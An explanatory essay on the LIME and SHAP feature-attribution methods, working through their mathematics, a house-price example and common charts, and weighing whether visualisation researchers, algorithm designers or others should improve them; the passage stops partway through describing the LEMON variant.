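# Who should refine explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP: visualisation researchers or algorithm designers?

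## What do LIME and SHAP compute, and how are the results shown?

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. A model that estimates house prices, or a patient's risk of a heart attack, may combine dozens of inputs, called *features*, in ways that nobody can follow by reading its code. For any one prediction, LIME and SHAP each produce a *feature attribution*, a list of numbers giving the amount by which each feature raised or lowered the result.

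Both methods were developed at the University of Washington, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016 and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. They are now the usual tools for explaining a model's predictions. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) compared how many stars programmers had given ten explanation methods on the code-sharing site GitHub, and SHAP and LIME had the most.

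Researchers can improve a LIME or SHAP explanation by changing either the algorithm that computes the numbers or the charts and interactive screens that display them. Work on the algorithm has mostly been done by machine-learning researchers, while visualisation researchers specialise in the displays. Whether this division of labour makes sense depends partly on what the numbers mean, which is less obvious than a bar chart makes it look.

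### LIME: imitating the model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the thought that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the vicinity of one case. LIME therefore trains a second, simple model to imitate the complex one there. The imitation is the *surrogate model*, and the attributions are its coefficients. The method never looks inside the complex model. It only sends in inputs and collects outputs, so it works on any kind of model, which is what "model-agnostic" means. The steps are these:

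1. Describe the case by parts that can be present or absent. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. For a table of numbers, the LIME software cuts each feature's range into quarters and counts a feature as "present" while its value stays in the same quarter as the case.
2. Perturb the case, that is, make many altered copies in which some of the parts are missing or changed. For tables the default is 5,000 copies.
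3. Query the complex model for its prediction on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original case.
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the weighted predictions and read off its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $x$ the case, and $G$ the family of simple models under consideration. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In the text experiments it took the form of a hard limit on the number of words in the explanation, so a concern for the reader's patience sits inside the algorithm's own objective. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's weighted squared error:

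$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which parts are present or absent in it, and $D$ is a distance measure. The *kernel width* $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with its distance from the case. Only the nearest copies matter when the width is small, while all copies count about equally when it is very large. The right value can't be derived from the theory. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned their settings by cross-validation, while the LIME package's documentation gives a default for tables of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

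In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what LIME's default version for tables does in practice. It measures distance by counting how many features have left their quarter, so a copy whose values barely differ from the original can count as far away if those values cross a boundary. It also draws each feature independently of the others. If large houses in the data always have many rooms, the altered copies will still include large houses with one room, and the model's predictions for them go into the explanation. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case give somewhat different coefficients. In most of their experiments, Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on each case and plotted the spread.

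### SHAP: dividing the prediction among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their rule from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is what they have won. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a feature's step usually depends on what came before it, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the mean. A feature's *Shapley value* is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be added:

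$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features that does not contain feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires substitute values for the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the average prediction over cases that agree with this one on the known features. To make the computation feasible, they suggested treating the features as independent and filling the gaps from a set of background data. When no features are known, $v$ is the *baseline*, the prediction to which the contributions are added. In the SHAP software, the baseline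 is normally the model's average output over the background data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other options: a row of zeros, the population mean, a draw from the training data, and custom references such as a blurred copy of an image.

Whatever the baseline, the attributions add up:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

The sum of the Shapley values equals the prediction minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and others call it completeness or additivity. They proved that only one additive attribution satisfies it together with two further conditions: a feature that is absent from the case gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. People often cite this theorem as the reason to prefer SHAP, but the attribution is unique only after someone has decided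 what "absent" means, which the theorem does not define.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. For models of any type Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which turns out to be LIME's weighted regression with a different kernel. For $M$ features, a copy that keeps $|z'|$ of them gets the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

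The weight is infinite for the copy that keeps everything and for the copy that keeps nothing, which forces the surrogate to match the prediction and the baseline exactly. The two methods are closely related, but Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's own weights were heuristic choices and do not in general recover the Shapley values.

### One house worked through

Suppose a model prices houses, in thousands, by the formula

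$$200+50a+30b+40ab$$

where $a$ is 1 if the house has a garden and 0 if it has none, and $b$ does the same for a nearby station. The last term is an interaction: a garden and a station together are worth 40 more than the two separately. The house in question has both, and the model's price is 320. How much of that is due to the garden?

For SHAP, the baseline is a house with neither the garden nor the station, at 200. If the garden comes first, it adds 50 and the station then adds 70. If the station comes first, it adds 30 and the garden then adds 90. Averaging the two orders gives 70 for the garden and 50 for the station, which splits the interaction equally between them. The averages sum to 120, which is 320 minus the baseline of 200.

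If LIME's sample contains each of the four possible houses once, and each missing feature divides a house's weight by four, the best-fitting surrogate is 174.4 + 82a + 62b.

| House | Model's price | LIME weight | Surrogate's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden and station | 320 | 1 | 318.4 |
| Garden only | 250 | 0.25 | 256.4 |
| Station only | 230 | 0.25 | 236.4 |
| Neither | 200 | 0.0625 | 174.4 |

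LIME's attributions are thus 82 and 62. The surrogate predicts 318.4 for the house, not 320, because a formula without an interaction term cannot match all four prices. The weights determine how large the error is for each price. Here the error is small for the house itself, but the prediction for the house with neither feature is 25.6 too low.

With equal weights, LIME gives 70 and 50, just as SHAP does. Each coefficient is then the difference between two averages. The garden's 70 is the difference between the average price of houses with a garden, 285, and of those without, 215. LIME's surrogate still differs from SHAP's, because it gives this house a price of 310. If each missing feature multiplies the weight by $t$, LIME's figure for the garden is 50 + 40/(1 + t). As $t$ approaches zero, the figure rises to 90, the amount this house's price would fall if the garden were removed. The package's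 default width for a table with two columns makes $t$ about 0.64, which gives about 74 for the garden.

These figures are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. A reader who sees a bar of length 82 cannot tell which one it shows, because the chart does not display the kernel width. Changing the kernel width can even reverse the direction of an effect. Lundberg and Lee tested an invented sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. LIME's coefficient for each symptom, calculated as for the house, is 5 − 8/(1 + t), which is 1 when the weights are equal, 0 when t is 0.6, and −1.4 when t is 0.25. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that coefficients can fall to zero in this way at certain kernel widths.

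SHAP also has hidden settings. If the background data contain all four kinds of house in equal numbers, instead of a single house with neither feature, the baseline rises to 250 and the attributions drop to 40 and 30. If half of the background houses have both features and half have neither, the baseline is 260, and the Shapley values for the same model and house depend on how the missing features are filled in. Treating gardens and stations as independent gives 35 and 25. Averaging only over houses that agree on the known feature gives 30 and 30, because in those data a garden always comes with a station, so knowing about either one determines the price.

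Real attributions differ from one another at least as much. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The bar chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot

A *bar chart* gives each feature a row, with a bar running right from a central line if the feature raised the prediction and left if it lowered it. For the house, SHAP's version has two bars, of 70 and 50, and shows neither the 200 nor the 320. SHAP's *bar plot* function also has a global version, which averages the absolute size of each feature's attributions over many cases. This version describes the model in general and doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered predictions. LIME has used bars since the 2016 paper, which showed them beside a newsgroup post with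 the important words highlighted, green for words that pointed to "Christianity" and magenta for "Atheism". Salih and colleagues describe LIME's display for tabular data as three panels: the predicted probabilities on the left, the surrogate's coefficients in the middle, and the case's actual values on the right.

A *waterfall plot* sets the bars end to end. In SHAP's version, the running total starts from the baseline at the bottom, and each row shifts it until the top row reaches the prediction. Red bars show upward steps and blue bars show downward ones. For the house, the total would start at 200, rise to 250 with the station and reach 320 with the garden. The plot makes the addition visible, but it suggests an order that the Shapley value does not have. A reader might well mistake 250 for the model's prediction for a house with a station and no garden, which is 230. By default, the plot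 shows ten rows and merges the smallest contributions into one. For some classifiers the units are log-odds, a transformed probability that few lay readers would recognise.

A *force plot* shows all the contributions on one horizontal axis. Those that raise the prediction appear on one side of the predicted value, and those that lower it appear on the other. For the house, both features raise the prediction, from the baseline of 200 to 320. By default the SHAP package labels only features that account for more than five per cent of the total absolute contribution.

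LIME's values do not fit the last two charts the way SHAP's do. If the bars started from SHAP's baseline of 200, LIME's values of 82 and 62 would bring the total to 344, a price that neither the model nor the surrogate gives. LIME's values have to be added to the surrogate's intercept, and the total is the surrogate's prediction. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, say that a reader can work out the final prediction from SHAP's values but not from LIME's, whereas LIME's are the better guide to what a small change in a feature would do. The house example partly supports this, since removing the garden lowers the predicted price by 90, and LIME's 82 is closer to that than SHAP's 70. But this result again depends on the kernel width.

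The people who invented the methods also supplied these charts. According to the SHAP project page, the software's algorithms and visualisations came mainly from Su-In Lee's laboratory at the University of Washington and from Microsoft Research. The force plot first appeared in one of the group's papers on a medical application. SHAP's developers adopted the waterfall chart, which already existed, and popularised it. Collaris and colleagues, a group of visualisation researchers, observe that such charts tend to be introduced with a new method "as an auxiliary contribution" and that hardly anyone then studies them in detail. Their own experiments, in which bar charts did as well as waterfall plots, came nine years after SHAP.

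### Four stages and the people who work on them

It helps to split the making of an explanation into four stages, since "the algorithm" and "the visualisation" are both too coarse.

Someone first has to *choose the quantity* to compute, which includes deciding what absence means, what the baseline is, and which altered copies count as near. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five such choices. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them in studies. The three choices that matter most for LIME and SHAP are the value function (the $v$ above), the reference, and the distribution of the perturbed copies. The kernel width is also part of choosing the quantity, although it looks like a technical detail. Machine-learning researchers do most of this work, with help from statistics and game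 theory.

*Estimating* the quantity is also mostly a job for algorithm designers. It includes deciding how many copies to draw, how to avoid a million evaluations, and how to exploit the structure of a particular type of model. Garreau and von Luxburg's main theorem shows why choosing the quantity and estimating it should be kept separate. As the number of copies grows, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values that depend on the kernel width. More computing power therefore brings the estimate closer to the chosen quantity but can't fix a bad choice of quantity.

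The next step is *displaying* the numbers, which is the specialty of visualisation researchers. Many of them work in *visual analytics*, which combines computation with interactive charts to help people analyse data and models. Finally, somebody *uses* the explanation, such as a doctor deciding whether to override a risk score, an engineer looking for a fault, or a buyer deciding what to bid. Researchers in human-computer interaction study this stage most, along with specialists from the field where the model is used.

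These divisions are only habits. Algorithm designers made SHAP's default charts, and the volunteers who now maintain the package work on both the algorithms and the display. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) for version 0.52.0 list fixes to how one estimator handles missing values and to the colours of a plot, and in an earlier release one contributor fixed errors in both Kernel SHAP and the colour maps. Some problems also involve two stages. LIME's software already calculates how well the surrogate fits and what it predicts for the case, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that users could see an estimate of the fit. Adding this to the standard bar chart would require no new mathematics. Deciding what a lay reader should do about a poor fit is harder, and requires someone who understands both the regression and lay readers.

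### What "better" can mean

Claims that one explanation improves on another often slide between several measures.

*Faithfulness*, often called fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on simple models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew the right features beforehand. On two sets of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features on average. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features, but weaker evidence that it measures their contributions correctly, because an explanation that gave the garden 70 and one that gave it 90 would both pass.

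A faithful explanation describes how a model works, which may differ from how the world works. Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of model on records of 1,500 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, yet SHAP ranked body mass index third of ten features for one of them and last for two others. These differences are better read as a warning to users than as a weakness of SHAP, which is how Salih and colleagues present them. Models that work differently ought to have different explanations, and none of the rankings is a finding about heart disease.

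*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or when the case changes slightly. LIME's explanations vary when recomputed because its copies of the case are random. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's default explanation for tables stays the same while the case's feature values remain in the same quarters, but can change completely when a value crosses into another quarter. Stability is worth little by itself, since a program that gave every feature the same score every time would be perfectly stable.

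*Understanding* means drawing correct conclusions from what one sees. Collaris and colleagues measured it with quiz questions about the size of each feature's effect, its direction, and how the effects add up. They asked separately how people felt about the charts. Lundberg and Lee's user study instead asked people to divide the credit in simple examples, such as the sickness score, and found that the answers agreed more with SHAP than with LIME. This suggests that SHAP's rule for sharing credit seems natural, at least to the 30 people who judged that score, but the study didn't test whether people can read a SHAP chart.

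*Felt trust* is the confidence that people report in a model or its explanation. *Appropriate reliance* means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One can rise while the other falls, as an experiment in the original LIME paper illustrates. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted the model. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This drop in trust was a success because the model was bad. The experiment is only indirect evidence about appropriate reliance, though, because the students judged the model as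 a whole and did not have to accept or reject its advice case by case.

A *trustworthy explanation* is faithful and stable and leads its readers to correct conclusions, whether or not they say they trust it.

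## Who argues for which division of labour?

The proposal that visualisation researchers should work on LIME and SHAP comes from visualisation researchers themselves. Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren (2024), in *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited*, surveyed 542 techniques that use charts or interactive screens to help people judge how far to trust a model. The first of the eight open challenges they list for their field is to improve popular explanation methods. They observe that experts in other fields made most of the well-known methods that present their results visually. Visualisation researchers could make these methods more interactive and draw the results better, or they could upgrade the algorithms themselves. As an example of the first route, the survey cites a system for exploring and steering partial dependence, the way a model's average prediction changes with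 a feature. Its example of the second is LEMON, a variant of LIME that samples the altered copies of the input differently.

Chatzimparmpas (2025) repeated the challenge in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* and named LIME and SHAP as examples. The challenge takes up one paragraph in each article. Neither article contains an argument for preferring one route, or a reason to expect that a visualisation researcher would improve an algorithm more than its inventors could.

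Chatzimparmpas's own systems suggest one possible reason. One of them, DeforestVis, imitates a complex model with a surrogate made of decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single split. The user chooses on screen how much faithfulness to trade for simplicity, and can then edit individual rules. The designer of such a tool has to decide at the same time what the surrogate computes and what the screen shows. Another system, t-viSNE, works with a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data and displays intermediate quantities that are normally hidden. LIME's standard chart similarly leaves out how well the surrogate fits the model, and a visualisation researcher may be quicker to notice that readers need this information.

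Chatzimparmpas warns, though, that data scientists given control of the settings may tune them until an explanation matches what they already believed. A slider for LIME's kernel width would make this easy. Some of the survey's other challenges also count against giving visualisation researchers the whole job. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues write that their field has been slow to take up new kinds of neural network, that many of its systems never reach real use, and that many people find the more advanced ones hard to navigate at first.

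### What the survey's counts can show

Of the 542 techniques, 459 appeared in venues that the survey classes as visualisation and 83 elsewhere. Only one appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest that visualisation researchers may be struggling to reach other fields, and that experts in those fields may not know what visualisation offers.

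The counts are weak evidence for either suggestion because of how the team collected the papers. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2020) set out the search rules, and the 2024 edition kept them. The team searched visualisation journals and conferences first, then machine-learning venues, where they added the search terms "visual" and "visualization". Their list of venues included a NeurIPS workshop but not the main conference. They could include a paper from an unlisted venue only if they found it in another paper's discussion of related work. They also excluded purely algorithmic solutions. A collection built this way would consist mostly of visualisation papers however well researchers in the two fields worked together.

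The survey's first edition did not include SHAP. Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP at NeurIPS in 2017, but the 2020 edition's table of venues, which accounts for all 200 of its techniques, has no paper from that conference. LEMON, the survey's own example of a better algorithm, also seems to be missing from the 542 techniques it counts. The 2024 table has one paper from the conference series where LEMON appeared, but that paper is from an earlier volume.

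The boundary between the two groups of venues is also debatable. The 459 counted under visualisation include 28 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and 24 from IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. CSCW, another human-computer interaction conference, is counted in the other group. Moving CHI and IUI there too would leave 407 techniques in visualisation venues and 135 elsewhere, lowering visualisation's share from 85 to 75 per cent.

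In the 2020 edition, 15 of the 200 techniques (under 8 per cent) came from outside visualisation venues. Of the 342 techniques added since then, 68 (about 20 per cent) did. Visualisation work may be spreading to other fields, although a more thorough search of those fields would produce the same rise.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues also drew a co-authorship network. Its largest cluster holds about 70 per cent of all the connections, up from 41 per cent in 2020. The network includes only people who wrote the selected papers, so the increase mostly reflects visualisation researchers becoming better connected with one another rather than more collaboration between fields. Some of the growth would be expected in any expanding network, since a single joint paper is enough to merge two clusters. Within the largest cluster, authors at Apple, Google and Microsoft are still somewhat separate from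 the academics.

The figures on user evaluation are more relevant to the division of labour. About 36 per cent of the techniques had no evaluation by users, against 51 per cent in 2020. Since the larger collection includes the earlier one, the share among the newly added techniques must be lower, at roughly 27 per cent. But "evaluation" here includes interviews with a few experts before, during or after development. The survey records standard user studies for 132 techniques and comparative ones for only 27, or 5 per cent of the total. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues explain that a new technique often has no direct counterpart to compare it with. A new display for SHAP, however, could be compared with the package's default charts.

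### Explanations built for their builders

Other researchers think the important missing expertise lies outside both visualisation and algorithms. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) borrowed the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers designing for themselves. They argued that AI researchers, themselves included, were doing the same with explanations, and that the people who understand a model best are often the wrong ones to judge what counts as a good explanation of it.

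As evidence, Miller and colleagues scored the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They set aside one of its 23 articles and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Only one of the 17 had clearly based its method on research into how people explain things. Evaluation with people made sense for 14 of them, and 4 had done it. Miller and colleagues call this a light scan and offer it only as an illustration. LIME was on the list, and it complicates their case. It scored zero for using social science, yet they praised Ribeiro and colleagues for running their own series of experiments to learn how people judge explanations. Algorithm designers can evidently study their users.

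The social science matters for the algorithm as well as the display. Miller and colleagues report wide agreement among philosophers and psychologists that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened *rather than something else*. If someone wonders why Mr Jones opened the window instead of turning on the air conditioning, "Because he was hot" is a poor answer. SHAP makes this kind of comparison against a baseline, but the reader does not normally choose the baseline.

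Suppose a buyer wants to know why a house with a garden near a station costs 320 when another house, with a garden but no station nearby, costs 250. SHAP would usually attribute 70 to the garden and 50 to the station, which doesn't explain the difference between the two prices. If the cheaper house becomes the baseline, the garden gets 0 and the station gets 70, which answers the buyer's question. The bar chart can keep the same design, but the quantity it shows has to change, and machine-learning researchers usually choose that quantity.

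Other findings are harder to use. People tend to give only one or two causes when they explain something, and they prefer simple explanations even to more probable ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful when the main aim is trust. This advice is risky for LIME and SHAP, because readers might well prefer an explanation with eight of its ten features removed but learn less about the model from it.

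They recommend that AI researchers work with social and behavioural scientists on both designing explanations and running experiments, but they do not ask for an experiment in every paper. They give visualisation only a small role, as a possible way of showing many causes at once.

Eight years later, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) published a much larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Their database search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 contained terms that suggested human testing. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested their explanations on people.

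The real figure is probably much higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent, but they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. They are also too harsh on the 2017 reading list, reporting that none of its papers had tested anything on people. Their remarks on quality are more troubling than the headline number. Many of the 128 evaluations asked participants little more than whether they found the result explainable, and did not test whether they drew correct conclusions from it.

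Specialists in human-computer interaction avoid such problems by building prototypes and revising them repeatedly with experts and users. According to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), explainability research has not fully adopted this approach, partly because most of the work is still about algorithms. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) say the trouble arises when engineers hand over their results. An engineer delivers a ranked list of influential variables and thinks the job is done, but the road-safety manager or clinician wants to know how a feasible intervention would change the prediction and whether the data can be trusted. Paterakis and colleagues call for the human sciences, human-computer interaction and AI to work together. They also propose that an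 AI agent built on a language model should select and translate explanations for each kind of user, which would move some of the display work from chart designers to software.

### Definitions before methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, that explainability researchers worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before agreeing on what an explanation was for or how to tell a good one from a bad one.

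One of their examples is LIME, whose users have to choose how large a neighbourhood to sample, although nobody has specified which aspect of the explanation that choice is supposed to control. In the house example, the garden's value changed with the kernel width, and a better chart could not show which value the reader needed. On this view, much of the work on both algorithms and displays is premature.

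Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The main contribution of 77 per cent of the papers was a new method. Only 11 per cent formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11 per cent included a user study, while 56 per cent claimed to have tested faithfulness. The model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88 per cent of a sample of just 25 answers. The questions were about what papers claim, so the 56 per cent figure doesn't measure how good the tests were.

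They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature attribution was the most popular type of explanation, and its 24 users named 16 different techniques. More than half of the respondents had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29 per cent mentioned rigorous research behind it. The two most common complaints, at 44 per cent each, were not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, which a better chart alone would not fix, and difficulty explaining the results to end users, which a better algorithm alone would not fix. Three quarters of the respondents said the methods had helped them at least moderately, but the sample is small, and people who like explanation methods may have been more willing to answer.

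One objection is that deep learning flourished for years with little theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since predictions got measurably better, and that explanation research has none. Their reply is convincing for choosing which quantity to measure, because people disagree about that, but less convincing for estimating the quantity once it is chosen. A designer can reduce the variation between two runs of LIME, and measure the reduction, without first deciding what counts as an explanation.

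The paper does not call for a halt to new methods. Its proposed order is logical rather than chronological, so researchers may start from an application and find out there which definition is missing. Machine-learning researchers would still do much of the defining, but they would need colleagues from human-computer interaction to find out whether a measure such as stability predicts how well people perform a particular task. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want conference reviewers to treat a well-formulated problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right. That could matter more than any appeal to collaborate, because researchers who want to publish currently have good reason to invent another method.

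### Doing without after-the-fact explanations

The most radical proposal is to stop explaining complex models and use models people can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and its reader cannot tell which cases those are.

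A surrogate model, such as a LIME explanation, can also match a model's output while misdescribing how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race. It then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, and not on race itself. If so, ProPublica's surrogate misdescribed COMPAS, though COMPAS could still be unfair.

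The argument about imperfect agreement fits LIME better than SHAP, whose exact values always add up to the prediction. But SHAP still discards information, because its single figure for the garden doesn't show the interaction with the station, which is visible in the house-price formula.

Rudin argues that readable models need not predict much worse than the complex models they would replace. On structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions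 considerably.

If Rudin is right, refining LIME and SHAP for high-stakes decisions is mostly wasted effort, whoever does it. The work would instead go to people who can design interpretable models with experts in each field, since what counts as interpretable differs between fields. Visualisation researchers could also contribute, because Rudin complains that machine-learning toolkits offer few useful interfaces for such models.

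The proposal has limits, which Rudin has since acknowledged. In the 2026 position paper, Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build an interpretable equivalent of many modern systems, including language models. For those systems, after-the-fact methods are often the only ones available. The case for replacement is therefore strongest for tables of meaningful features, where people often use LIME and SHAP.

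In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (February 2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues also want to move on from after-the-fact explanation, but their main remedy is to have experts in each field test and certify a system's outputs, much as doctors came to rely on paracetamol through clinical trials without fully understanding how it works. Research on models' inner workings would continue, for developers and scientists. LIME and SHAP could remain as debugging tools, but ordinary users would rely on the certificate and would not need an explanation.

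They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model, shown with explanations, lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. This is good evidence that explanations can fail as a safeguard, but it does not show that they caused the harm, which came from the biased model.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that no refinement could, even in principle, make an explanation of a complex model both faithful and understandable, because a faithful explanation is too complicated for users and one they can follow is no longer faithful. This may be true of a single fixed picture, but interactive displays let a reader start with a summary and open up the details where they matter. Experiments are needed to test whether this solves the problem. Afroogh and colleagues report that Hoffman, reviewing 34 explanation systems, found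 that interactive adaptation contributed most to users' understanding and was also the approach designers used least. They count this against attempts to explain black boxes at all, but it could equally be a reason to build more interactive explanations.

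## How far has changing LIME's algorithm improved its explanations?

In the house example, LIME could use every possible altered copy because there were only four. With more features, it has to use a random sample of copies, so its attributions depend on which ones are drawn. A chart can warn readers about the resulting errors, but removing them requires a different algorithm.

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) sorts 48 of them by the steps each one alters. Only 12 change how the explanation looks, and the rest change just the computation.

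### Four faults in the computation

Two runs of LIME on the same case can give very different explanations. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME on 100 photographs with ten random seeds each, at its default kernel width for images. They compared the 20 highest-scoring patches from each run using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. The index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 altered copies of each photograph, which means that two runs shared roughly 11 of their 20 patches. In a photograph with 40 patches, two lists drawn at random would share ten on average.

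Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the weights LIME gives its copies. At the default width of 0.25, a copy that lacks a single patch gets a weight of about one ten-millionth, and a copy that lacks 10 patches out of 20 gets about $10^{-70}$. LIME removes each patch with a probability of one half, so nearly all its copies lack about half their patches and get negligible weights. LIME's regression also penalises large coefficients, and when the weights are this small, the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero and leaves a ranking that is mostly noise.

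Other tests have found LIME much more stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports running LIME ten times on each of 100 images. The rankings of the top ten patches agreed closely between runs, scoring 0.889 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Two variants of LIME did worse. On tabular data, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) found that LIME's coefficients hardly changed between runs, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 on all eight datasets.

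The distance measure may account for some of this disagreement. LIME can use either straight-line or cosine distance (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020, *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*). Under cosine distance, the copy that lacks half its patches would get a weight of about 0.25 at the same kernel width, not $10^{-70}$. So whether LIME is unstable depends heavily on its settings.

Copies can also be too far from the case. When LIME doesn't divide a table's numeric values into quartiles, it draws the copies' values from bell curves centred on the average of the training data, wherever the case is. The more features there are, the less likely a copy is to be close to the case in all of them. Collaris, Gajane and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *LEMON* with two artificial models, which returned "true" inside a many-dimensional box or ball and "false" outside it. They chose a case on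 the boundary where only the first feature should matter, so they knew the right attribution. With narrow kernels, LIME's attributions were already quite inaccurate at 10 to 20 features. For a box with 15 features, LIME gave sizeable scores to features that had no effect there.

A wider kernel gives meaningful weight to more copies, but then the explanation is no longer local. LIME's default width for tables grows with the square root of the number of features, $n$. If every column has a standard deviation of one, a random row lies about $\sqrt{n}$ from the average, so for a case near the average, a typical copy keeps about two fifths of the full weight, however many features there are. Collaris, Gajane and colleagues think this can hardly be called local. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the alternative of running LIME repeatedly with different settings to find a suitable width for each case.

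Even with ideal copies, the surrogate would still be a straight line, which can't follow a curve. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. LIME's $R^2$ was 0.297 for a neural network that predicted Californian house prices and 0.243 for one that read handwritten digits. For the digit network, the surrogate's coefficients were almost the same on every run, even though it fitted the model poorly.

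### LEMON: drawing the copies where they count

LIME draws copies widely and then discounts the distant ones. LEMON draws them from the neighbourhood that the kernel defines, so it has nothing to discount. It makes each copy in three steps:

1. Pick a random direction, by drawing $n$ numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing them by the length of the resulting vector. Call the result $s$.
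2. Pick a random distance $r$ from the distribution below.
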